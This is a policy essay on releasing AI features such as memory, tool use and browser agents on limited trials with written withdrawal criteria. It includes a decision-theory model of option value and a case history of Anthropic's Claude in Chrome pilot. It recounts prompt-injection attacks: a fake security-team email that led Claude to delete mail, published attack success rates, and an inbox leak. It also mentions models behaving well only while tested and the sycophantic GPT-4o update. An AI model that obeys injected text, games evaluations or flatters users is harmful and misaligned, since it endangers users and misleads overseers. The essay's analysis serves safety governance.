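# Releasing Frontier AI Features on Trial, with a Right to Withdraw Them

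## What a trial release is

A trial release makes a new feature of an AI system available for a limited time, or to a limited number of users, under conditions for keeping or withdrawing it that the company set in advance. The feature is usually an addition to an existing product, as when a chatbot begins to remember earlier conversations or a web browser begins to fill in forms by itself. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tend to release such additions gradually, but they are much vaguer about what would make them withdraw one.

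A trial release needs a limit on time, users, or both. It needs withdrawal criteria, which are written rules for which observations, over what period, lead to which restrictions. It also needs a person or body with both a reversal right, which is the recognised power to restrict or withdraw the feature, and the technical means to do so.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a hypothetical rule that comes close to a withdrawal criterion. Once users mark more than 3% of a model's answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic switch cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. The rule specifies an observation and a restriction, but not the period over which to measure the 3%, which matters because an hourly figure varies far more than a weekly one. Without any such rule, a company ends up deciding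 whether to withdraw a feature when customers, revenue and reputation already depend on it.

### Memory, tool use and autonomy

A chatbot's memory feature stores information about a user for use in later sessions. Google's chatbot Gemini already draws on past conversations, and in November 2026 Google added a summary where users can see, correct and delete what Gemini has stored (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). Officially, the summary was for adults in the US on a Google AI plan. Android Authority, which published the report, found it working on a free account outside the US, so a company's stated limits on who can use a feature do not always hold in practice.

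Tool use means that a model operates other software, such as a browser, a mailbox or a program that runs code. A language model by itself only produces text. With tools, some of that text is commands, which other software carries out, returning the results to the model as new input. Autonomy is how much of this the model does without a person approving each step.

OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas, released in October 2025, combined the three. It had optional memories and an "agent mode" that carried out tasks on web pages. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) described a demonstration in which a "take control" button and a red "stop" button were displayed while the agent worked. Users could watch the agent or leave it to work on its own. Parents could turn off memories and agent mode for their children, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, and the browser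 still worked without them.

As a hypothetical example with round numbers, suppose a company has built a browser assistant that remembers details about its users, such as their address, usual airline and unfinished errands. It opens pages, reads email and fills in forms, and in its least restrictive setting it books flights without asking. At full release, people would start 10 million sessions a day. The company begins with 1% of that, or 100,000 sessions a day, and has to decide before the first session what would make it stop the trial.

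### Rollouts, betas and vetted partners

A staged rollout is a release to a growing share of users, with or without withdrawal criteria. Google's "auto browse", which lets Chrome carry out tasks on its own, is a current example. It began with subscribers to Google's two most expensive AI plans, and in December 2026 Google extended it to a cheaper plan in the US and India (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). Google limited who could use the feature and can presumably switch it off, but the rollout would be a trial release only if Google had also written down what would make it reduce the number of users.

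A "beta" or "research preview" can come closer. In August 2025 Anthropic offered a version of its model Claude that works inside the Chrome browser to 1,000 subscribers of its Max plan. The main worry was prompt injection, in which text in a web page or document tricks a model into following an outsider's instructions. In one test described in Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, an email that claimed to come from a security team asked for messages to be deleted, and Claude deleted the user's mail without checking. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic wanted that figure "much closer to zero" before it let many more people in. The pilot therefore had a limit on users and a rough condition for growth, but no end date and no result that would have closed it. Anthropic later widened access to everyone on the Max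 plan, citing better defences against the same attacks.

The contract behind such labels gives the company wide discretion. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide beta services "as-is" and "on a temporary basis", and cap the company's liability at $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is less. For developers, Anthropic's *Beta headers* adds that experimental features may change or be removed in future releases. Customers can learn from these documents that a feature might be withdrawn, but not what would lead the company to withdraw it. A withdrawal criterion would limit the company's discretion, which may be one reason these terms contain none.

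Restricting access to vetted partners determines who may use a system but can leave everything else undecided. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that in June 2026 OpenAI, at the request of the Trump administration, at first offered its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the US government had cleared. Vetting lowers the chance of misuse but does little to settle what happens if the model itself misbehaves while a reputable customer, such as a bank, is using it.

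A developer that decides not to release a feature needs no plan for withdrawing it, because outsiders have no access to lose. The developer also gets no evidence about how outsiders would use the feature.

### Withdrawing a feature and withdrawing a model

The model is the trained network that produces the text. A feature is something the company builds around the model or allows it to do. If a company withdraws a model, every application that relied on it breaks unless the company provides a fallback, which is the model or feature that users get instead. Withdrawing a feature can be much less disruptive. Microsoft dropped AI search of the browsing history from its Edge browser in June 2026, after a backlash described in *Microsoft just pulled the plug on Edge's creepy AI history search* (Okemwa, 2026), but users still had the browser.

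A product can also close while some of its features survive. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it would close Atlas, but MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Browser Amid Major Changes* (2026) reported that some of the agent features were moving to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension. The closure should therefore not be counted as withdrawing an autonomous agent. The company with the invented assistant could similarly switch off memory and leave the rest, keep memory but require the user's approval for every purchase, or replace the underlying model without changing anything users can see.

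All of these choices assume that the model runs on the company's own computers. Once outsiders have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers set in training that make up the model), the company cannot withdraw them.

### From GPT-2 to gradual deployment

The best-known early attempt at a cautious release ran into this problem. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (or weights), but declined to publish it and released a version with 117 million parameters instead. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that the model could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. In May the company called its approach "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models of increasing size and studying the effects between releases. It released a version with 345 million parameters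 that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

The pauses in GPT-2's release timetable did produce evidence. Before the last stage, OpenAI reported a survey by partners at Cornell University in which people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next smaller model. The small difference made the company more inclined to publish. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". If it had, it could have held back the next model, but nobody could have withdrawn the ones already released.

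A company can even lose control of the release schedule. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first and publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

From June 2020 OpenAI gave developers access to its newer models through an interface and kept the weights to itself, so it could withdraw the models later. Its stated policy became to learn from gradual deployment. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) promised release to "a steadily broadening group of people", because "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". By 2025 the company called this iterative deployment, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former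 head of policy research at OpenAI who had co-written the 2019 announcement, accused the company of rewriting that history.

Iterative deployment, as OpenAI describes it, has no stopping rule. *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, and that the company would then "significantly change" its plans. It does not specify how far the balance would have to shift or who would measure it.

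### Five corrections and four phases

O'Brien, Ee and Williams studied the neglected half of the problem, which is what a developer can do after a release goes wrong. They had catastrophic risks in mind and covered only models that the developer still controls. Their paper sorts "deployment corrections" into five kinds, most of which stop well short of shutdown. The right-hand column shows how each would apply to the invented assistant.

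| Correction | Measures in the framework | The browser assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on users | Block some users or groups, or admit only those on a list | Keep the assistant for a few hundred vetted testers |
| Limits on frequency | Cap prompts, commands to other software, users or applications | Allow 20 actions an hour |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, reset sessions, restrict fine-tuning (further training by users), limit autonomy | Require approval for each step |
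| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer narrower models, limit tool use | Block mailboxes and banking sites |
| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market, cut the power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Remove the model and give users a fallback |

A developer can combine these and set some of them to trigger automatically. The 2023 list has no entry for memory that carries over between sessions. The closest measures it includes are resetting sessions and reducing how much text a model can take into account at once.

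The response has four phases. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds, arranges fallbacks for customers who cannot do without the service, and writes down who may make decisions. During monitoring and analysis, it gathers data and separates real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it first warns the authorities and partners and contains the damage, for instance by disabling an account. Fixing the cause may take far longer. In recovery and follow-up, the developer decides whether to restore service, notifies customers and perhaps refunds them, and reviews why nobody caught the problem earlier.

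This plan is for incidents, so the model stays on the market unless an incident leads to its removal. A trial release uses nearly all of the same procedures but adds a limit, after which the feature stays only if there is a good enough case for keeping it.

Companies have since written down parts of such plans. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, cites Anthropic's documented steps for slowing, then suspending, then ending a customer's access. Those steps come from a usage policy and apply to customers who break the rules, not to features that fail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews companies' published policies on severe risks from their most capable models. One of these companies accepts removal from the market "as a last resort" but doesn't specify precisely what would trigger it.

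### Why run a trial, and why not

The main reason for trials is that some risks show only in use. Testers cannot try every application, attackers invent new methods after the launch, and a model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. OpenAI had prepared for people to use GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, for political disinformation, but it met a much wider range of abuse, including spam for dubious medical products, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). In a stronger and more recent example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model for very long tasks exposed failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. A company that sells AI has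 an interest in concluding that it learns about safety by deploying models, but OpenAI was also admitting that its own tests had failed, and the pause came while few people had access.

The main objection to a trial release is that it exposes real people to risk and may never end. Even in a one per cent trial, a fault that strikes one session in 10,000 would affect the invented assistant's users about ten times a day, and most of them would not think of themselves as test subjects. Whether that is justified depends on the expected value of what the company learns and on whether it would act on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before much else depended on either, but O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to be less willing to withdraw a model once other products rely on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute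 (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, rejects the whole approach for the most powerful systems. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. A right to withdraw is worth very little against such a harm, because nobody would be left to exercise it. MIRI's objection is much weaker for a browser assistant that might delete someone's mail.

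## Choosing which features to release on trial

A trial makes sense if the company can learn something from it and still act on what it learns. Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s, mostly for decisions about forests.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that might run through public forests. Destroying a forest would be irreversible, but planners who spared it could still build the road later and might learn in the meantime how much the forest was worth. A standard cost-benefit analysis omits the value of being able to learn before deciding, because it replaces each uncertain future value with its average. Henry proved that planners who use this method make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*,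 independently reached the same conclusion and called the omitted value quasi-option value.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out formally. In simplified notation:

quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D is the future value of developing the land, P is the future value of preserving it, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Planners can expect E[max(D, P)] if they learn the truth before choosing, but only max(E[D], E[P]) if they choose now. The difference is the option value. It is never negative, because planners who learn more can still make the choice they would have made anyway. It is zero if they learn nothing, or if nothing they could learn would change their choice. A trial whose results could not alter the company's decision therefore has no option value, however much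 data it produces.

An irreversible decision can still be justified. Arrow and Fisher, quoted in Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), say only that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which planners then weigh against the costs as usual. The effect can also be fairly small. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the effect mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of value right.

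In the original models, information arrives with time, whether or not anyone clears the forest. A trial release depends on information that arrives only if people use the feature. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. Their example is oil off the California coast, where exploratory wells are the likely way to find out whether there is enough to sell. They accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for doing some of the activity, but they ask whether the activity is really the only source of the information, and how much of it is needed. They think research could settle most questions about environmental costs without anyone clearing land.

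A company can test much of an AI feature on dummy accounts full of invented mail, and it would be hard to defend exposing customers to learn the same things. Other conditions are harder to reproduce. Anthropic justified its browser pilot partly on the grounds that internal tests cannot replicate what people ask for, which sites they visit and how malicious content appears in practice. If the first thousand users reveal most of that, there is little reason to expose a hundred thousand, unless the harm is rare.

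In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People can control a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect the rest of Collingridge's work, which includes several remedies. He advised decision-makers to keep options open and to prefer technologies whose faults are quick to find and cheap to fix. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". His examples of technologies that are hard to correct included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the space shuttle, which needed long lead times, a lot of capital and specialised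 infrastructure. By contrast, a company can often switch off a feature within minutes if it runs on the company's own servers. The control cost rises as people and other firms come to rely on the feature. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes quickly, its workings are opaque and it spreads across many sectors.

A trial is meant to show a feature's effects while the feature is still easy to control. It does not help with harms that appear only when nearly everybody uses a feature. If airlines changed their prices because millions of assistants were booking flights at once, a 1% trial would not reveal it.

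### What a trial is worth

Suppose the company with the invented browser assistant is considering a new feature. There is a 0.8 probability that the feature is good and worth +100, in arbitrary units, to users, bystanders and the company combined. There is a 0.2 probability that it is bad and worth −600 if it stays. Releasing it to everyone permanently has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40. Not releasing it is worth 0, so without a trial the company should drop the feature even though it is probably good.

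If the company could learn for free whether the feature is good, it would release it only if it is, and could expect 0.8 × 100 = 80. That is the quasi-option value in this example and the most that any trial could be worth.

A real trial falls short of that. It delays the benefit of a good feature, which lowers its value to +95, and it detects a bad feature with probability 0.9. If the company then withdraws the bad feature, the total loss is 10, including any harm done during the trial. The company's follow-through is the probability that it withdraws a feature once the withdrawal criterion has been met. The table compares a follow-through of 1 with a follow-through of 0.5.

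| Outcome | Value | Probability if follow-through is certain | Contribution | Probability if follow-through is one half | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good feature stays | +95 | 0.80 | +76.0 | 0.80 | +76.0 |
| Bad feature, detected and withdrawn | −10 | 0.18 | −1.8 | 0.09 | −0.9 |
| Bad feature, detected but kept | −600 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | −54.0 |
| Bad feature, not detected | −600 | 0.02 | −12.0 | 0.02 | −12.0 |
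| Expected value of the trial | | | **62.2** | | **9.1** |

The trial captures more than three quarters of the possible 80 if the company is certain to withdraw a feature it knows is bad, but is barely worth running if the chance of withdrawal is one half. Nearly all of the difference comes from cases in which the company knows the feature is bad and keeps it anyway.

For any follow-through f, the value of the trial is −44 + 106.2 × f, which is zero when f is 44 ÷ 106.2, or about 41%. A company that would withdraw a failed feature less often than that should not run the trial, because not releasing the feature is better. At a follow-through of zero, the trial is worth −44, slightly worse than an immediate full release, because the trial delays the benefit and prevents none of the harm.

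The 41% depends on how likely the trial is to detect a bad feature. If d is the probability of detection and f is the probability that the company follows through by withdrawing the feature, the value is −44 + 118 × d × f, which is positive only when d × f exceeds about 37%. If the trial detects half of bad features, the company has to follow through about 75% of the time. If it detects a third of them, even perfect follow-through isn't enough.

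The value of a trial also depends heavily on the company's opinion of its own feature. If the estimated probability that the feature is good rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the trial is worth +25.5 even if the company would never withdraw anything. An overconfident company can therefore conclude that a trial is justified while having no real intention of ending it. I think this problem matters more in practice than any refinement of the model, and the obvious check is to have someone outside the product team estimate the probability.

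The example leaves out false alarms. If 10% of good features wrongly fail the trial and the company always acts on the result, it loses the 95 and incurs the 10 in 8% of all cases, which lowers the value of the trial from 62.2 to 53.8. The follow-through needed to break even then rises from 41% to 45%. The example also treats follow-through as a fixed number, although a company is probably least willing to withdraw a feature that has become popular. Finally, it adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same people. One user might save ten minutes on a booking while a stranger's confidential email leaks from that user's mailbox, and they might not agree that the sum is what matters.

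### What remains after the switch is off

The cost of 10 after a withdrawal is the most optimistic number in the example. It is realistic only if turning a feature off undoes nearly all of its effects, which is roughly true for some capabilities but clearly false for others.

**Memory** leaves data behind after the company switches it off. The company still holds the addresses, airlines and errands that the invented assistant stored, and must decide whether to delete them. Deletion protects users from a later theft, but it also destroys evidence of what went wrong and details that some users wanted to keep. A malicious page may also have planted a false detail in the memory, which will remain after the company fixes the original fault until somebody removes it.

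Microsoft's Recall shows how much the timing of a withdrawal matters. Recall takes snapshots of a computer's screen so that users can search for anything they have looked at. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for a new class of Windows machines called Copilot+ PCs. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul* reported that the original version kept screenshots and activity logs in unencrypted files. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default* reported that it was also on by default, and that researchers soon described several ways for malware to steal the data.

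Microsoft first tried to repair Recall before its planned release on 18 June. In its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, the company promised to leave Recall off unless users chose it, to encrypt the search index and to require users to prove their presence through Windows Hello, the system's sign-in by face, fingerprint or PIN. Later that month it pulled Recall from the launch. According to the blogger Voss, Microsoft then missed a release window in October, gave a redesigned version to volunteer testers in November and made it generally available in April 2025.

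Microsoft could do this with little disruption because hardly any customers had Recall yet, so there were few snapshots to delete and few habits to break. The researchers had also found the worst flaws before the launch, so this was not dependent learning in Fisher and Hanemann's sense. A public trial would have exposed people's screens to discover flaws that a security review could have found.

The relaunched version of Recall is easier for users to reverse. They can delete what it has stored and uninstall it, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft relaunches Recall on Copilot+ Windows PCs after privacy overhaul*. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* says that snapshots stay on the user's device and that the company does not receive them. This protects privacy, but it means any clean-up has to happen on each machine.

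The dispute continued in March 2026, when Alexander Hagenah, who had written a tool to extract data from Recall's first version, released a new one aimed at how Recall handles data after the user has signed in. According to Voss, Microsoft's David Weston replied in April that this was "not a bypass". Simões (2026) reported in *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada* that by October Microsoft was testing another tool that resembles Recall but drops the monitoring. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* calls this tool Context Vault and reports that some people disliked the idea of it too.

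Withdrawing **tool use** doesn't undo the actions a model has already taken, and how much that matters depends on the tool. A model that only reads web pages doesn't change them. If it saves a draft, the user can delete it. A flight booking may be refundable for a fee, but an email can't be unsent.

ChatGPT's early browsing feature was at the harmless end of this range. OpenAI released it as a beta to paying subscribers in May 2023 and disabled it on 3 July, after finding that it sometimes displayed the full text of a web page when a user asked for it, against the wishes of the site's owner. Subscribers could fall back on the chatbot without web access. The withdrawal left behind only the text people had already copied, and would have been much messier if the feature had been able to place orders. OpenAI brought browsing back in late September, after changing it so that websites could control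 its access, and web search has since become a standard part of ChatGPT. The withdrawal lasted less than three months and does not seem to have done the product any lasting damage.

Withdrawing a feature that other companies' products depend on is harder than removing a chatbot's web access. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that raises the hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and start-ups build widely adopted products on them. Then journalists discover that people are using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services, and takes several months to lift the restriction. Changing this one number interrupts every business that depended on it, so O'Brien and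 colleagues want developers to reserve the right in their contracts to make such changes.

**Autonomy** also changes users' habits. People who approve each step keep some idea of what the assistant is doing, but those who have stopped approving steps may also have stopped checking the results. When the company withdraws the autonomy, they have to resume work that they have forgotten how to do or did not know was being done. Some users may also be distressed to lose an assistant they have grown attached to.

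Greater autonomy also makes the lasting effects of tool use worse, because nobody is there to stop a bad action partway through. Anthropic's browser extension is the best-documented example of a company increasing autonomy and the number of users at the same time.

Anthropic's August 2025 pilot began with sensible limits on irreversible harm. The company blocked financial sites, had Claude ask before buying or publishing anything, and advised testers to keep it away from legal and medical information. Some safeguards for sensitive actions remained even in the experimental autonomous mode, in which Anthropic ran its published attack tests. With the new defences, the overall attack success rate across 29 scenarios was 11.2%, but the rate for four browser-specific attack types fell from 35.7% to zero.

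Two days before the launch, Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely.

The next table combines the expansion dates in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) with the attack rates the company published at each stage.

| Date | Access | Some of the additions | Published attack success rate with safeguards |
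| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | Reading, clicking and navigating | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue in the background | None in the release notes |
| 29 September 2025 | The rest of the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs | None in the release notes |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and whole plans carried out after one approval | 1.4% for the most resistant model, on a different test |
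| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, as a beta | Recorded workflows that Claude can repeat | None in the release notes |
| 2026 | All paid plans, as a finished product | Actions without individual approval | 0% to 0.3% for recent models, on a harder test |

Access grew tenfold in the first three weeks. The extension also changed at every stage, and a trial of one version gives only indirect evidence about the next. By November, Anthropic was releasing a considerably more autonomous extension than the first thousand users had tried.

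The attack rates cannot be read as a single downward trend either. For the November figure, Anthropic used an automated attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each environment. The 1.4% was for Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company had made the extension's default model in October, had a rate of 2.4%. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

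The later test makes the November decision look less well founded. Anthropic reported in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that no attack on its original test still succeeded against its newest models, so it retired the test and adopted stronger attacks from professional testers. These attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. The 16.7% doesn't measure how often attacks on real users succeeded that winter, because the testers chose their attacks for strength and some may not have existed yet. But the 1.4% success rate covered only the methods Anthropic knew about in November, and within weeks the company had extended access to every paid plan.

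With the newer safeguards, no attack on the harder test succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in what Anthropic called low-severity scenarios. It is fair to credit some of this improvement to the trial, since Anthropic trains its models and safeguards partly on attacks observed in use.

Some faults were outside the scope of these tests. In March 2026 The Hacker News (2026) reported that a flaw in the extension itself had let any website give Claude instructions as if they came from the user. Anthropic patched it. By then the Chrome Web Store listed more than 3 million users (VPNCentral, *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*), 3,000 times as many as in the original pilot. In July, Udinmwen's *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (2026) reported another gap, which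 researchers said they had raised with the company several times. At the Black Hat security conference that summer, researchers demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers. In the attack on Claude in Chrome, a request to summarise an inbox was enough to leak the user's mail, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

Anthropic has nevertheless kept expanding. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* announced a browser inside Anthropic's desktop app that is on by default for several plans, and says that the safeguards cannot eliminate the risk. Anthropic could still switch all of this off, but it would now have to do so for millions of people, some of whom have scheduled tasks they no longer watch.

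**Open model weights** can hardly be released on a limited trial, because users keep their copies and can pass them on. Giving the weights to 1% of users therefore differs little from giving them to everybody. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model can become more dangerous after its release, as people find new ways to connect it to tools or organise it into agents. A developer can respond by tightening access if it hosts the model, but not if it has released the weights.

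A company can still run a trial on its own servers before publishing a model's weights. The trial is worth doing, but it provides little evidence of what people will do with the model once they can retrain it and remove its safeguards.

### When a trial is the wrong choice

The worked example can also include harm that remains after a withdrawal. Let C be the total loss after a withdrawal, which was 10 in the earlier calculation. If follow-through is certain, the trial is worth 64 − 0.18 × C, which falls to zero when C is about 356. A trial of this feature is therefore a mistake if more than about 59% of the harm of −600 would remain after the company withdrew it. If the probability of follow-through is one half, the limit on C drops to about 111, which is less than a fifth of the harm.

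Irreversibility alone is too strict a test, because almost everything an assistant does is irreversible in some small way. It would forbid a trial in which the assistant might send a clumsy email. Irreversible harm should stop a trial only if it is serious enough to outweigh the gains, or if the company has no right to impose it for the sake of learning. The precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration has a similar threshold. It applies to threats of serious and irreversible damage, where a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000).

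A small trial reduces the number of people harmed, but not how badly each is harmed. At ten faulty sessions a day, a 1% trial of the invented assistant would affect about 300 people in 30 days. That might be tolerable if each had to cancel a hotel room, but not if each lost their savings, even though a full release would harm a hundred times as many people.

If a single user could cause a disaster with a feature, restricting it to 1% of users makes the disaster less likely but no smaller. Suppose a full release would lead to 50 such disasters a year. A month-long trial with 1% of users would lead to an expected 0.04, or roughly a one in 25 chance of a disaster. This assumes that dangerous users are no more eager than others to join the trial. They may well be more eager, which would make the chance higher. When a disaster would kill many people, a one in 25 chance is far too great a risk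 to take for the information the trial would provide.

Before starting a trial, the company should imagine discovering on the last day that the feature is bad and withdrawing it at once. If the harm done by then would be both serious and irreparable, or if a single event among the trial users could be catastrophic, a trial is the wrong choice. The company should keep testing the feature without public users, or change it until its failures are easier to undo.

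If a feature of the browser assistant would fail the test, the developer can often change it. Reading pages and filling in forms for the user to submit would pass. Permanently deleting mail without approval would fail, but moving it to a folder for 30 days would probably pass. Unsupervised payments might pass with a low spending limit and a day's delay before the money leaves the account. Publishing the underlying model's weights would fail.

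## Writing the withdrawal criteria

A company that has decided to run a trial still has to write down what would end it. In the invented browser assistant example, the company could promise to withdraw a feature "if it proves unsafe", and no one there would object, because the promise commits them to nothing. Product managers and safety staff would discover only after something went wrong that they had meant different things by it.

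### The parts of a criterion

Here is a better attempt, for the assistant's freedom to buy things without asking:

> If reviewers confirm three or more sessions within any seven days in which the assistant bought something its user had not asked for, then within four hours the company will make the assistant ask before every purchase. The head of safety will decide when to lift this restriction. The company will publish this rule before the trial begins.

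The rule has seven parts: a measurement (unrequested purchases), a threshold (three sessions), a period (any seven days), an action (asking before every purchase), a deadline (four hours), a person who decides, and a commitment to publish. Leaving any of them out would give a reluctant company a way to delay.

Defining what to measure is usually harder than choosing the number. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 the policy described this as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) explained in its notes on the policy that this could mean either that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive, which need not double the rate of progress. The company reworded the threshold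 in April, and again in July after people asked whether it would be crossed if progress held steady but would have slowed without AI. The threshold would not be crossed in that case. Anthropic conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

An unrequested purchase is much easier to define, but some cases are ambiguous. If a user asks for a flight to Paris, meaning the one in France, and the assistant books one to Paris, Texas, the user arguably requested it. The criterion should settle such cases in advance. It should also specify the source of the count, because users report only the faults they notice, and those who have stopped checking the assistant's work notice few.

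The threshold can be a count, a rate or a comparison with the previous version. Three sessions a week in the 1% trial is about one session in 233,000. At full release the same rate would produce 300 cases a week, so the company has to restate a count as a rate before it expands the trial. If a single case would be serious enough, the threshold should be one. A rule that covers "any seven days" catches two cases on a Sunday and two more on the Monday, which a rule based on calendar weeks would miss.

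A deadline does little if the company decides when the clock starts. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised that for the worst jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards), it would "immediately" begin to deploy preliminary mitigations "upon confirmation of severity", but it set no limit on how long confirmation may take. The sample rule above has the same weakness, because nothing happens until reviewers confirm the third case. It would be better to start the clock at the third credible report and let reviewers lift the restriction if the report turns out to be wrong.

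The criterion should name the person who decides by position, with a deputy, since faults also occur during holidays.

Publishing the withdrawal rule lets outsiders check whether the company followed it. This probably makes the company more likely to do so, because ignoring a published rule is more embarrassing than ignoring a private one. But attackers also learn how much they can get away with before the company acts. A company can publish the measurement, the action and the deadline while keeping its detection methods private. Anthropic already does something similar with its reports on catastrophic risk. It acknowledges each redaction and shows the full text to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

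### Automatic triggers and triggers for review

Once a threshold is crossed, either software applies the restriction or people meet to discuss it. O'Brien and colleagues imagined an automatic rule that cuts off most users once 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, allows for both approaches in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which describes thresholds that trigger "additional scrutiny and/or safeguards".

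An automatic trigger is fast, and it avoids arguments over whether to restrict a popular feature while the figures are still in doubt. However, it works only for things that software can count reliably, and outsiders can set it off on purpose. A rival or a prankster could shut down the assistant for an afternoon by filing a few hundred false complaints.

Reviewers can throw out false complaints and ask whether the real ones have a common cause that a narrower restriction would fix. They can also weigh evidence that nobody has put into numbers. But reviews take time, and the people who know most about the feature tend to be those who built it and want to keep it.

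A company does not have to choose one or the other, because it can restrict the feature automatically while people review the alarm. Whether it should depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that the alarm is genuine, h the net harm per hour of leaving a faulty feature on, and c the loss per hour from pausing a feature that is fine. Pausing during the review is worthwhile if

p × h > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c ÷ (c + h).

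The length of the review doesn't affect whether to pause, because the harm from a real fault and the harm from a needless pause both grow in proportion to it. If an hour of a real fault does nine times as much harm as an hour of needless pause, the company should pause whenever the alarm is more than 10% likely to be genuine. If the two are equally harmful, it should pause only when the alarm is more likely to be genuine than false. This assumes that a pause does no lasting damage, which is true of asking before each purchase but less true of cutting off a business that runs on the feature.

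A modest restriction can take effect automatically when a withdrawal criterion is met, and people can then decide whether to lift it or go further. If nobody decides by the deadline, the restriction should stay, so that the product team has to justify restoring the feature rather than safety staff having to justify removing it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had no such arrangement when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By OpenAI's count, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. These details come from two OpenAI posts, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

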